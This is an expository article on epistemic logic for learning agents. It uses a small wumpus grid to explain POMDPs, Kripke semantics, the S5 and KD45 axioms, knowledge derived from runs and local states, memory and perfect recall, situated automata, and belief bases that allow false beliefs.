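# Epistemic logic for learning agents: specifying what an agent believes and knows, and making its behaviour depend on it

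## Agents with a partial view, and the logic of possible worlds

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It represents an agent's information as the set of situations the agent cannot rule out, and the agent counts as knowing a statement when the statement is true in all of them. The idea goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 work is usually taken as the starting point of the modern subject, according to *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015). Computer scientists later took it up because a process in a computer network also has to act with a limited view of the whole system.

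Programs that learn by trial and error also seldom observe everything that their success depends on, and a designer may want their behaviour to depend on what they know. For example, "do not enter a room unless you know that it is empty" is a natural instruction to give a robot. Making this instruction precise requires a model of action under partial observation and a definition of knowing.

### Acting without seeing the hidden state

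The standard model of such action is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It was developed in operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from that field to choosing actions in artificial intelligence. At each step the environment is in some hidden state, which includes everything the agent cannot observe. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward.

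Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, write a POMDP as a tuple with eight parts. With one letter changed, it is (Σ, A, t, Ω, O, r, I, T), where

- Σ is a finite set of hidden states and A a finite set of actions;
- t(σ, a, σ′) is the probability that action a leads from hidden state σ to hidden state σ′;
- Ω is a finite set of observations, and O(σ) gives the probability of each observation in σ;
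- r(σ, a, σ′) is the reward for that transition;
- I is the probability distribution from which the initial hidden state comes, and T is the set of terminal states, in which an episode ends.

The agent cannot see σ directly, so it chooses its action using its history so far, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₖ), which lists the observations it has received and the actions it has taken. In general, a policy π is a function from histories to actions. Real agents keep some summary of the history, and the policy acts on that summary. Everything the next action can depend on makes up the agent's local state, which the next section defines. A good policy has a high expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for such a policy by running many episodes and shifting towards the actions that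 earned more reward. It does not need to have t or O in advance.

### A grid with one monster

The example used throughout is a small version of the "wumpus world" from AI textbooks. It has the same rules as the version Engesser and colleagues use, but a smaller board. Cell (x, y) is in column x and row y.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | (1,3) | (2,3) | (3,3), goal |
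| Row 2 | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| Row 1 | (1,1), start | (2,1) | (3,1) |

The agent starts at (1,1) and must reach (3,3). It can move Up, Down, Left or Right or do nothing, and a move into the wall has no effect. A monster, the wumpus, is equally likely to be in any of the other seven cells and never moves. Entering its cell is fatal. A cell smells if and only if the monster is orthogonally adjacent to it, and the agent notices only the smell of the cell it is in.

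As a POMDP, the grid has 9 × 7 = 63 hidden states, each a pair of the agent's cell and the monster's cell. The agent observes its own cell and whether there is a smell. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for dying. Movement is deterministic, and the only random event is the placing of the monster before the episode begins. To the agent, however, the same move can turn out differently from one episode to the next, because the outcome depends on the monster's cell, which it does not see.

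The grid also shows why a policy needs the history. Suppose the agent smells nothing at (1,1), goes Up and notices a smell at (1,2). The monster is then at (1,3) or (2,2), and a step Right into (2,2) is fatal half the time. If the agent had first visited (2,1), smelled nothing there and come back before going Up, its observation at (1,2) would be the same, but the lack of smell at (2,1) would rule out (2,2), so the step Right would be safe. A policy that depended only on the latest observation would have to treat the two cases alike.

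Reward alone may not discourage an agent from risking death. If (1,1) smells, the monster is in one of the two cells that the agent can step into. An agent that moves anyway dies with probability ½, and if it survives, it knows where the monster is and can walk safely to the goal. Without discounting, moving has an expected return of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as staying put forever. A designer who wants to prevent the gamble can adjust the numbers until moving is worth less than staying, or can state directly that the agent should enter a cell only if it knows the cell is free, which requires a definition of "knows".

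### Kripke models

The definition uses a structure named after the logician Saul Kripke. For a single agent, a Kripke model is a triple M = (W, R, V):

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds, each one complete way things could be, as far as the model describes them;
- R is the accessibility relation, where w R v means that in world w the agent considers world v possible;
- V fixes which basic statements, or atoms, are true in which world.

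When the agent is at the start and knows its own position, each world only has to specify where the monster is. So there are seven worlds: w₁₂, w₁₃, w₂₁, w₂₂, w₂₃, w₃₁ and w₃₂, with the monster at (1,2), (1,3) and so on. Let the atom m₁₂ stand for "the monster is at (1,2)", and likewise for the other cells. Then m₁₂ is true in w₁₂ and false in the other six worlds.

Write M, w ⊨ φ for "the formula φ is true at world w of model M". The rules for building up truth are

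- M, w ⊨ p if and only if V makes the atom p true at w;
- M, w ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at w;
- M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if φ and ψ are both true at w;
- M, w ⊨ Kφ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R v.

The other connectives, ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"), are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. Only the last clause, for K, is new. Kφ reads "the agent knows φ", and its truth at w depends on all the worlds accessible from w. The formula ¬K¬φ means that φ is true in at least one accessible world, that is, the agent considers φ possible.

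On arrival, the agent has observed only whether (1,1) smells. It can therefore tell two worlds apart only if (1,1) smells in one and not in the other, and R relates any two worlds that agree on this. Two formulas worth evaluating are K(¬m₁₂ ∧ ¬m₂₁), "the agent knows that both neighbouring cells are free", and K¬m₂₂, "the agent knows that the centre is free".

| Actual world | Smell at (1,1) | Accessible worlds | K(¬m₁₂ ∧ ¬m₂₁) | K¬m₂₂ |
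|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₂ or w₂₁ | yes | w₁₂, w₂₁ | false | true |
| w₁₃, w₂₂, w₂₃, w₃₁ or w₃₂ | no | w₁₃, w₂₂, w₂₃, w₃₁, w₃₂ | true | false |

If the agent smells nothing, five worlds remain. The monster isn't next to the start in any of them, so the agent knows that it can move either way. It does not know that the centre is free, since w₂₂ is among the five. This holds even if the actual world is w₁₃, where the centre is free, because a statement can be true in the actual world without the agent knowing it.

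If the agent notices a smell, only two worlds remain. It has more information than before but fewer safe options. It knows that the centre is free but cannot get there without risking its life. It also knows that at least one of its two neighbours is free, K(¬m₁₂ ∨ ¬m₂₁), but neither K¬m₁₂ nor K¬m₂₁ holds. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues discuss a card game with the same structure, in which a player knows that some announcement would achieve her aim but does not know which one. A condition for safe action must therefore apply K to a specific move, because "the agent knows that some move is safe" is true in all seven worlds and does not help the agent choose one.

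Belief has the same truth condition as knowledge but uses a different relation between worlds. Bφ, "the agent believes φ", is true at w if and only if φ is true in every world that the agent at w considers possible, and w itself may not be one of them. (Writers on POMDPs generally use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over hidden states.) After a smell-free start, each of the five remaining worlds has probability 1/5, so the centre is free with probability 4/5. The logic does not represent this probability. In a finite model where every accessible world has positive probability, the agent knows φ exactly when φ has probability 1. This strict standard works well when a mistake would be fatal, but much less well for everyday risks that an agent has good reason to take.

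### What the axioms require of the agent

So far, R can be any relation, including one under which the agent "knows" falsehoods. Logicians rule out such relations with axioms, each of which corresponds to a property of R.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for the agent | Property of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | It knows what follows from what it knows | none: true for every R |
| T | Kφ → φ | What it knows is true | reflexive: w R w |
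| D | Kφ → ¬K¬φ | It never knows both a statement and its negation | serial: every w has some v with w R v |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | If it knows something, it knows that it does | transitive: w R v and v R u give w R u |
| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If it does not know something, it knows that it does not | Euclidean: w R v and w R u give v R u |

The letter K names both an axiom and the knowledge operator. Axiom T matches reflexivity. If R is reflexive and Kφ is true at w, then φ is true in every world accessible from w, including w itself. Conversely, if some w is not accessible from itself, an atom that is true everywhere except at w is false there, yet the agent at w "knows" it. Axiom D matches seriality, which rules out worlds with no accessible worlds. In such a world, Kφ would be true for every φ, even when φ is a contradiction.

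Axiom 5, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, follows from the Euclidean property. Suppose that the agent at w does not know φ. Then φ is false in some accessible world u. The Euclidean property makes u accessible from every world v that the agent considers possible, so the agent does not know φ at any such v, and K¬Kφ holds at w. In the grid, an agent that smells something at (1,1) does not know that the cell above it is free. It considers w₁₂ and w₂₁ possible, and in each of them it would consider the same two worlds possible, so it also knows that it does not know. This matters in practice because an agent can hold back from a move only if it can detect its own ignorance.

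S5, the usual logic of knowledge, consists of K, T, 4 and 5, together with ordinary propositional logic and a rule under which the agent knows every provable formula. Its models are those in which R is an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. T and 5 alone guarantee this. If w R v, then since w R w holds, the Euclidean property gives v R w, so R is symmetric. If w R v and v R u, then symmetry gives v R w, and the Euclidean property gives w R u, so R is transitive. Whenever R means "the agent has received the same information in both worlds", it is an equivalence relation, so all of S5 holds without further assumptions.

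T is too strong for belief, because beliefs can be false. Replacing it with D gives the system KD45, in which beliefs are consistent and introspective but need not be true. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* follows the common practice of using S5 for knowledge and either KD45 or K45 for belief. K45 also drops D, so it allows an agent to hold contradictory beliefs.

A faulty sensor shows the difference. Suppose that the agent's nose never registers anything and that the agent trusts it. In each of the seven worlds, the agent then considers the same five worlds possible. This relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, but it is not reflexive at w₁₂ or w₂₁. If the monster is at (1,2), both B¬m₁₂ and m₁₂ are true. The agent is sure that the cell above is free, so it goes Up and dies, even though its beliefs satisfy every axiom of KD45.

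The agent also could not have caught the error by examining its own beliefs. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) proves that a formula φ is provable in S5 if and only if Kφ is provable in KD45. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom of S5, an agent that obeys KD45 believes that whatever it believes is true. This is because accessibility in KD45 is Euclidean, so every world the agent considers possible is accessible from itself. Kφ → φ can therefore fail at the actual world, but not at any world the agent considers possible. Whether a belief amounts to knowledge depends on the environment as well as the agent, so someone with access to the hidden state has to judge it.

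Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call the axioms idealisations, and think negative introspection, axiom 5, is the most debatable. For example, a reader who had never heard of Moore's paradox did not know that she did not know what it was. This objection has less force for an artificial agent whose designer supplies the relation R, because the designer has listed all the worlds and atoms in advance. Axiom K and the rule about provable formulas are harder to justify, because they make the agent logically omniscient. Under them, someone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be, whereas a program needs time to compute such consequences.

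A program can evaluate a formula by labelling each world with the subformulas true there, starting with the shortest. It gives a world w the label Kφ when every world accessible from w already has the label φ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the formula and the model. But the model can be large, since n atoms allow up to 2ⁿ worlds. The seven monster atoms would allow 128 worlds, and only the rule that there is exactly one monster reduces these to seven. Engesser and colleagues trained a learner on a 7 by 7 grid with two monsters, which can be placed in 1,081 ways.

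### Where the relation comes from, how it changes, and how action can depend on it

These calculations all started from a given relation R. The definition of a Kripke model allows any relation, and a POMDP does not supply one for its agent, so we need to say where R comes from. We can derive it from the agent's observations and memory, as the example did informally with the smell at (1,1). Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objects that the usual semantics is too abstract and too far from the specification of an agent, and instead computes the relation from a belief base, a finite set of formulas that the agent holds explicitly.

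The relation must also change as the agent moves. If the agent smells nothing at (1,1) and then nothing at (1,2), only three of the five worlds remain, and a fixed R cannot represent this. A faulty observation can also remove the actual world from the set, and it is not obvious how the agent should restore it.

The last question is how an agent's actions can depend on what it knows or believes. A policy takes the agent's history, or some summary of it, as input. But the truth of K¬m₁₂ is a fact about a model with seven worlds, and the agent does not know which of them is actual. The agent can use the instruction "go Up only if K¬m₁₂" only if it can work out from what it has observed and remembered whether K¬m₁₂ is true.

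## What an agent knows, derived from its observations and memory

The runs-and-systems model derives the accessibility relation from a description of the agent and its environment, so nobody has to supply it by hand. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* credits the model to Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, who built on earlier work by Halpern and Moses. The model covers any number of agents, and the single agent in the grid is the simplest case.

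### From local states to knowledge

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, builds the model from the following parts:

- A global state is a snapshot of everything at one moment. With one agent it is a pair (σ, ℓ), where σ is the hidden state and ℓ is the agent's local state.
- The local state holds the information that the agent may use when it chooses its next action. It could be the full contents of a memory, the sequence of all events the agent has observed, or the current state of a finite automaton.
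- A run r assigns a global state r(t) to each time t = 0, 1, 2, …. The agent's local state at that time is rₐ(t).
- A system S is a set of runs, namely those that could happen.

A point (r, t) is a run together with a time. Two points are indistinguishable to the agent, written (r, t) ≈ (r′, t′), if and only if rₐ(t) = r′ₐ(t′). Points serve as the possible worlds and ≈ as the accessibility relation, so the truth condition for knowledge becomes

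- S, r, t ⊨ Kφ if and only if S, r′, t′ ⊨ φ for every point (r′, t′) of S with (r′, t′) ≈ (r, t).

In words, the agent knows φ if φ is true whenever the agent is in its present local state, in any possible run. The times t and t′ may differ, because an agent without a clock may be unable to tell its third step from its tenth.

A POMDP yields a system once the designer has fixed the agent's policy and the way it updates its memory. A run belongs to the system if its initial hidden state and every transition, observation and action in it have a probability above zero. In the grid nothing is random after the placing of the monster, so a deterministic policy gives exactly seven runs, one for each monster cell. (After an episode ends, its last state simply repeats.)

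Having the same local state is a form of equality, so ≈ is an equivalence relation, and K satisfies all the axioms of S5.

Within a given system, Kφ also has the same truth value at all points where the agent has the same local state. A designer can therefore work out in advance, for every local state, whether the agent knows φ, without looking at the hidden state of any particular run. The agent itself may not have access to that answer.

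The agent with the broken nose never smells anything, so its local state at (1,1) is the same wherever the monster is. As far as it can tell, the monster could be in any of the seven cells, so K¬m₁₂ is false in every run. Under this definition, the agent may be sure that the cell above is free, but it does not know this, even when it is true. Knowledge derived from runs cannot be mistaken, but the designer may specify the wrong runs. A designer who leaves out the runs in which the nose is broken, for example, will credit the agent with knowledge it does not have.

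### Sensing, memory and the set of possible runs

An agent's knowledge depends on its local state, which is made up of what it senses and remembers, and also on the set of possible runs, which is easier to overlook. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If messages can be lost or delayed, Alice does not know at time 2 that her message has arrived, because in another possible run she is in the same local state and the message has not arrived. If every message arrives after exactly one step, she does know, even though the run and her local state are the same as before.

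Adding runs to a system and changing nothing else can remove an agent's knowledge of facts about the hidden state but never create it, because such a fact must then be true at more points for the agent to know it. Robotics researchers still build systems this way. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) describes the robots and their environment as state machines, and computes each observation from the environment's state and possible interference by an adversary. The more kinds of interference the designer allows, the less the robots know about their surroundings.

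The agent's policy also helps determine which runs are possible. Suppose the agent is at (1,2), smells nothing and remembers nothing. The monster cannot be at (1,3) or (2,2), because the agent would smell it, or at (1,2), because the agent is alive. If the agent moves at random, it can reach (1,2) with the monster in any of the other four cells, (2,1), (2,3), (3,1) and (3,2), so it does not know that (2,1) is free.

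Now suppose that the agent, still without memory, only enters cells that it knows to be free. Every episode starts at (1,1). If the monster is at (2,1), the agent smells it from the start but cannot tell whether it is to the right or above. It knows neither cell to be free, so it never leaves. The agent is therefore never at (1,2) when the monster is at (2,1). If the agent makes the same observation at (1,2) as before, the monster can only be at (2,3), (3,1) or (3,2). The agent now knows that (2,1) is free, even though its memory is still empty, because it would not have left the start if the monster were there.

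This policy refers to what the agent knows, which depends on the runs, which in turn depend on the policy. This circularity can cause problems in general, but it is harmless here because every placement of the monster is possible at the start of an episode, whatever the agent does later.

| Agent at (1,2), no smell there | Monster cells left open | K¬m₂₁ |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, moves at random | (2,1), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) | false |
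| No memory, enters only cells it knows to be free | (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) | true |
| Full memory, smelled nothing at (1,1), then went Up | (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) | true |
| Full memory, noticed a smell at (1,1), went Up anyway | (2,1) | false |

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* represents a protocol (its term for the agents' policies) as the system of all admissible runs consistent with that protocol. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on its policy, even if nothing in its memory describes that policy.

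A single agent that remembers its whole history gains nothing from this effect, because its record contains every observation that influenced its past actions. If a different monster cell would have produced the same observations after the same actions, the agent could have taken those actions there too. Its choices therefore rule out only cells that its observations also rule out. The policy can rule out more cells only when the agent has forgotten some of the observations that led to its actions.

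What an agent knows depends on the policies of other agents, even if it has a perfect memory. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a line each hold a number, and the first must print the largest. The first agent holds 75 and receives the message that the second agent's value is 100. If agents report only their own values, 100 may not be the maximum. But if, starting from the far end, each agent passes on the larger of its own value and the one it has received, the first agent can conclude from the same message that 100 is the maximum.

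An agent can learn even from the absence of a message. Suppose all agents start at the same time, messages take one step per link, and agents forward a value only if it is larger than any they have sent before. The first agent hears of the value 100 at time 1. If it knows that no other agent is more than three links away, and it has received no further messages by time 3, it then knows that 100 is the maximum.

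### Perfect recall and forgetting

An agent has perfect recall if its local state encodes all its earlier local states. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* points out that agents need not have perfect recall. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use a closely related condition, which they call cumulative knowledge. Under this condition, an agent that cannot distinguish two global states must have gone through the same sequence of local states to reach each, ignoring immediate repetitions.

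An agent with perfect recall never loses its knowledge of a statement that stays true once it is true, such as any statement about the position of a stationary monster. Suppose the agent knows such a statement φ at time t. At any later time, every point the agent considers possible lies on a run in which it was earlier in the same local state as at time t. The agent knew φ in that local state, so φ was true then and has stayed true. Since φ is therefore true at every point the agent considers possible, the agent still knows φ.

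An agent without memory can lose such knowledge in one step. If it moves at random and smells nothing at (1,1), it knows that (2,1) is free. After one step to (1,2), it no longer knows this, although the monster has not moved.

The grid offers five actions, so there are 5ⁿ possible action sequences after n steps, and an agent that remembers everything needs unbounded memory if it runs forever. As Fagin and colleagues note, a machine with finitely many states can still have cumulative knowledge over a limited interaction if it can store the whole history.

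An agent can often store much less. Moses observes that a single extra bit is enough to remember that a particular action has taken place. In the grid, one bit could record whether the agent has found (2,1) free of smell. If the agent then notices a smell at (1,2) and the bit is set, it knows that the monster is at (1,3) and that (2,2) is safe. Without the bit, a memoryless random walker cannot tell which of the two cells holds the monster. Seven bits, one for each cell where the monster might be, can store everything the agent has learned about the monster, though not the route it took.

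Whether agents forget can also affect what they can know about one another, as a puzzle from Fagin and colleagues shows. Let p be a statement about nature, such as "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether p is true, but she is certain that if p is true, Bob knows it, and that if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. S5 allows this. But suppose that Alice and Bob never forget, that each begins with an independent observation of nature, and that p does not affect their communication. If p were false, neither would know this, and Bob could truthfully tell Alice that he did not know p to be true. Alice would then conclude that p was false. They would have discovered a fact about nature by talking, although neither had any information about it, which is impossible. So p must be true. Alice can reason the same way, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption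 that she does not.

The contradiction disappears if Bob can forget that p is false but can never forget that it is true. He might first tell Alice that he knows whether p is true, and later that he does not know p to be false. Alice then cannot tell whether p is true or Bob has forgotten that it is false. The axioms of S5 are true in both cases, but they are incomplete for two or more agents that meet all three conditions, because S5 cannot prove every principle that holds for such agents. Fagin and colleagues show that S5 is complete if any one of the conditions is dropped.

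### Knowledge in machines that contain no sentences

The definition of K does not require the agent to store a statement of what it knows. *Formal theories of knowledge in AI and robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. The paper presents this situated-automata approach as an alternative to the usual view in artificial intelligence in the 1980s, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from its stored sentences. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) explains that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas if knowledge is defined as a correlation of this kind.

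The definition applies to parts of a machine as well as to the whole. In the version that Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) give in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, a location a is any part that can hold a value, such as a register. Its information when it holds the value v is

Mₐ(v) = {(r, t) : a holds v at time t in run r}.

When location a holds v, it carries the information that φ if φ is true at every point in the set Mₐ(v). If a second location b holds u, the two together carry the information Mₐ(v) ∩ M_b(u), so a designer can build parts separately and combine their information.

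For example, let the seven bits for the monster stand for the cells (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,1) and (3,2), in that order, with 1 meaning that the monster may be there. The register starts at 1111111. When the agent smells nothing at (1,1), the circuit clears the bits that are 0 in the pattern 0101111, which are those for (1,2) and (2,1). When the agent then smells nothing at (1,2), the circuit applies the pattern 0010111 in the same way, and the register becomes 0000111. The fourth bit is now 0, so the machine knows that the monster is not in the centre, even though it contains only a register and some fixed patterns, with no formula ¬m₂₂ and no rule about smells.

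Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe how to derive such a machine from a description of its environment. If the register holds v and the input is u, the next value of the register is

f(u, v) = rep(next(M_in(u) ∩ Mₐ(v))).

M_in(u) is the information in the input. The function "next" gives the strongest condition that must hold one step later, and "rep" returns a value that represents as much of this condition as the register can express. If the initial value and the inputs are accurate, then by induction on time every later value is accurate too. The designer has to use an approximate description of how the world changes, because the world is not fully determined until the machine is part of it. The machine's own policy can add information beyond what the designer put in, as with the agent that never leaves a smelly start.

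Their compiler, Ruler, takes the conditions to track and a set of logical rules describing the environment. It does the logical inference in advance and produces a circuit that updates its state in constant time, so the machine does not have to reason while it acts. The circuit can still be impractically large, since computing an arbitrary Boolean function in constant time may take exponentially many gates.

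Real sensors make errors, and K makes no allowance for rare ones. If the nose gave a wrong reading once in a thousand times, independently at each step, no reading would exclude any cell. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, extended the theory to probabilistic correlations, but components are then harder to combine, because a condition that is very likely given the state of one component may be very unlikely given the states of the others. Their solution was to have the designer state bounds on the probabilities that hold when only part of the machine's state is known.

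### The objection that this is only correlation

The definition applies even to very simple things, such as the switch of a bed lamp, an example Moses uses. When the switch is off, the lamp is unlit in every possible run, so the switch "knows" that the lamp is off. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit if the bulb, plug and cord work in every run, but not if the bulb can burn out. Replacing an everlasting bulb with an ordinary one therefore removes the switch's knowledge that the lamp is lit, even though the switch itself hasn't changed.

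*A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* gives a similar example in which an agent sees a variable y but not a variable x. If x can have various initial values, the agent never knows whether x = 0. If x = 0 is the only possible initial value, the agent knows it at all times, even though it never sees x.

One objection is that these examples describe only correlation, and that knowledge requires more. Alex Flint pressed this point in a series of posts. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), he asks what it would mean physically for knowledge to accumulate in a region of a closed system. In one of his examples, a go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course and drives on, while a hard drive stores the readings of many sensors. The hard drive holds much more information about the track than a go-kart that models the next turn would, but none of it affects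 the steering.

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tries a test based on action instead. The test moves the agent into a different environment partway through and compares its performance with that of an agent that was there from the start. A go-kart that has planned for a right turn does badly if the turn suddenly goes left, and its loss of performance measures what it had learned about the track. The go-kart with the hard drive drives just as it would have anyway, so it counts as knowing little. But the test misses knowledge that is never acted on. Flint imagines a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline before the ship sinks. The test detects nothing, though it would be odd to deny that the map contained knowledge.

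The definition of a local state resolves part of the objection, because a local state includes only information that the agent may use in choosing its next action. If the go-kart's steering has no access to the hard drive, the drive is not part of the go-kart's local state, and its contents do not count as the go-kart's knowledge. But if the steering could read the drive and never does, all of the contents count, which still seems to credit the go-kart with too much knowledge.

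The runs-and-systems definition also ignores how much work it takes to derive a fact. An agent whose local state contains the product of two large primes counts as knowing both primes, even if factoring the number would take it centuries. Lorenzo, a commenter on Flint's series, suggested counting the yes-or-no questions that an uninformed observer could answer by examining a region with limited effort. In reply, Flint compared a chemistry textbook with the research papers behind it, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus that produced the data. An observer can answer more questions with each than with the one before, but only by doing more work.

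Fagin and colleagues concede that their notion of knowledge is external. A process cannot use it to answer questions about what it knows. They intend it for the designer who reasons about the system, and intuitions about what counts as "knowledge" matter little for this purpose.

 

The designer of a safe agent needs to find out whether what the agent senses and stores is enough to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. This is determined by how the agent's local state correlates with the state of its environment. If the same local state occurs both with and without a monster in the next cell, no program can make it safe to step there from that state. Moses proves a theorem about action based on this observation.

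The reply is weaker for Flint's own purpose, which is to detect knowledge in machines produced by large-scale search, such as trained neural networks. He ends his series unsatisfied with every definition he tried. He distinguishes accounts of knowledge that help people build a machine from accounts that help them interpret one for which they have no blueprint. The runs-and-systems definition is of the first kind, because someone has to specify the local state and the possible runs before using it. For a trained network, identifying the local state may itself take research.

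### What a trained policy knows when it is deployed

What an agent knows depends on the set of runs, so it can change even when the agent's trained policy stays the same. Suppose the agent without memory from the earlier example, which enters only cells it knows to be free, has reached (2,2) and notices a smell. The monster must be in a neighbouring cell: (1,2), (2,1), (2,3) or (3,2). In training, every episode began at (1,1), and the agent left only if there was no smell there, so the monster cannot be at (1,2) or (2,1). The agent therefore knows that it can safely step back Down to (2,1), and a learner could acquire this habit without ever dying from it.

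Suppose the deployed agent sometimes starts an episode at (2,2), with the monster equally likely to be in any other cell except (1,1). The agent's policy, sensors and local state are the same as in training, but each of the four neighbouring cells may now contain the monster. The agent no longer knows that (2,1) is free, and if it notices a smell on its first move and steps Down, it dies with probability ¼.

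Good results do not show that the agent had the knowledge, even during training. K covers every possible run, but training samples only some of them. If a sensor fails once in a million episodes, a learner may never encounter the failure, but the runs in which it occurs are still part of the system.

With perfect recall, the agent that starts at (2,2) would at least be in a different local state from one that walked there, because its history would begin at (2,2). A designer could make it stay where it is whenever its history starts in an unfamiliar place. A trained network without such a rule would still choose some action, and its performance in training would give no reason to expect that action to be safe, because no history of this kind occurred in training.

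## Beliefs that may be false: belief bases and background assumptions

The agent with the broken nose goes Up because it is sure that (1,2) is free. If the monster is there, S5 cannot express this certainty. By axiom T everything known is true, so K¬m₁₂ is false, and a designer can say only that the agent does not know the cell to be free. That is true but does not explain the move, because an agent with no opinion about (1,2) does not know it to be free either.

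A model needs the belief operator B to describe the mistake, because the worlds accessible under B need not include the actual one. For knowledge, the accessible worlds were the points at which the agent has the same local state, which always include the actual point. For a mistaken agent, the rule for choosing accessible worlds must also take account of the content of what the agent has stored.

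### Computing the relation from a belief base

In Lorini's semantics the agent stores formulas, and it considers possible the states in which those formulas are true. Engesser and colleagues use the following version for a learning agent (some letters differ here):

- A state w is the set of atoms that are true in it. Besides facts such as m₁₂, the atoms include formulas of the form △α, which read "the agent explicitly believes α".
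- The belief base at w is Base(w) = {α : △α ∈ w}.
- w R v if and only if Base(w) = Base(v) and every formula in Base(w) is true at v.
- U is the set of states that satisfy the background assumptions.
- □φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v in U such that w R v.

The formula □φ reads "the agent implicitly believes φ". The actual state w need not belong to U.

*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) compares this with the runs-and-systems model. Both compute accessibility from a description of the state, but the runs-and-systems model leaves the local state abstract, while here the local state is the belief base itself. Requiring equal bases is therefore the same as the runs-and-systems condition of equal local states. The requirement that everything in the base be true at v allows for false beliefs. The agent trusts its base, so it discards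 every state in which part of the base is false, even if that state is the actual one.

*Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) describes an agent's belief base as its private information and the background assumptions as public information. An agent implicitly believes whatever it can deduce from the two together. Because the background assumptions are public, agents can also use them to reason about each other's beliefs. In an example from Lorini, the background assumptions contain p → q, agent 2's base contains p, and agent 1's base contains p and "agent 2 explicitly believes p". Agent 1 then implicitly believes that agent 2 implicitly believes q, because both agents reason with p → q.

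### Two ways of being wrong

For the 3 by 3 grid, let posₓᵧ mean that the agent is at (x, y) and sₓᵧ mean that the cell at (x, y) smells. The background assumptions are that the agent is in exactly one cell, that there is exactly one monster, which is in one of the seven cells other than the start and the goal, and that a cell smells if and only if the monster is orthogonally adjacent to it.

Suppose the monster is at (1,2), the agent is at (1,1), and its broken nose has just reported no smell. The state is

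w = {pos₁₁, m₁₂, s₁₁, s₁₃, s₂₂, △pos₁₁, △¬s₁₁}.

The belief base at w is {pos₁₁, ¬s₁₁}, where pos₁₁ is true and ¬s₁₁ is false. A state in U is accessible from w if it has the same base, the agent is at (1,1), and (1,1) does not smell. There are five such states, with the monster at (1,3), (2,2), (2,3), (3,1) or (3,2). The monster is not at (1,2) in any of them, so □¬m₁₂ is true at w although ¬m₁₂ is false there. The state w satisfies all the background assumptions and so belongs to U, but it is not accessible from itself because ¬s₁₁ is false at w.

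An agent with perfect senses can also have false beliefs if its background assumptions are wrong. Suppose there are two monsters, at (1,3) and (3,1). The agent smells nothing at (1,1), then goes Up to (1,2) and smells something. It goes back, moves Right to (2,1) and smells something there too. Every formula in its base is true. But it assumes there is only one monster, which must then be in the centre, the only cell next to both (1,2) and (2,1) where it could be. The agent concludes that (3,1) is free, steps Right and dies.

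| | Broken nose | Second monster |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters | (1,2) | (1,3) and (3,1) |
| Belief base | pos₁₁, ¬s₁₁ | pos₂₁, ¬s₁₁, s₁₂, s₂₁ |
| False explicit beliefs | ¬s₁₁ | none |
| Is the actual state in U? | yes | no |
| Fatal implicit belief | ¬m₁₂ | ¬m₃₁ |

Better sensors would have saved the agent with the broken nose but not the other agent, whose designer has to correct the general facts it reasons with.

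Small differences in the wording of those facts also matter. Engesser and colleagues list, for their own grid, the rules that every cell adjacent to a monster smells and that a cell without a smell is not adjacent to a monster. These rules are contrapositives, so they are equivalent. Taken literally, they let the agent infer free cells from the absence of a smell, but it can infer nothing from the presence of one, because a cell might smell for no reason. To locate a monster by smell, the agent also needs the converse rule, that every smelly cell is adjacent to a monster.

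### Introspection and inconsistent bases

Base(w) alone determines which states are accessible from w, and every accessible state has that same base. So if w R v, the same states are accessible from w and from v. It follows that if w R v and v R u, then w R u, so R is transitive. Likewise, if w R v and w R u, then v R u, so R is Euclidean. Implicit belief therefore satisfies the introspection axioms 4 and 5, and the agent is right about its own beliefs even when it is wrong about the monster.

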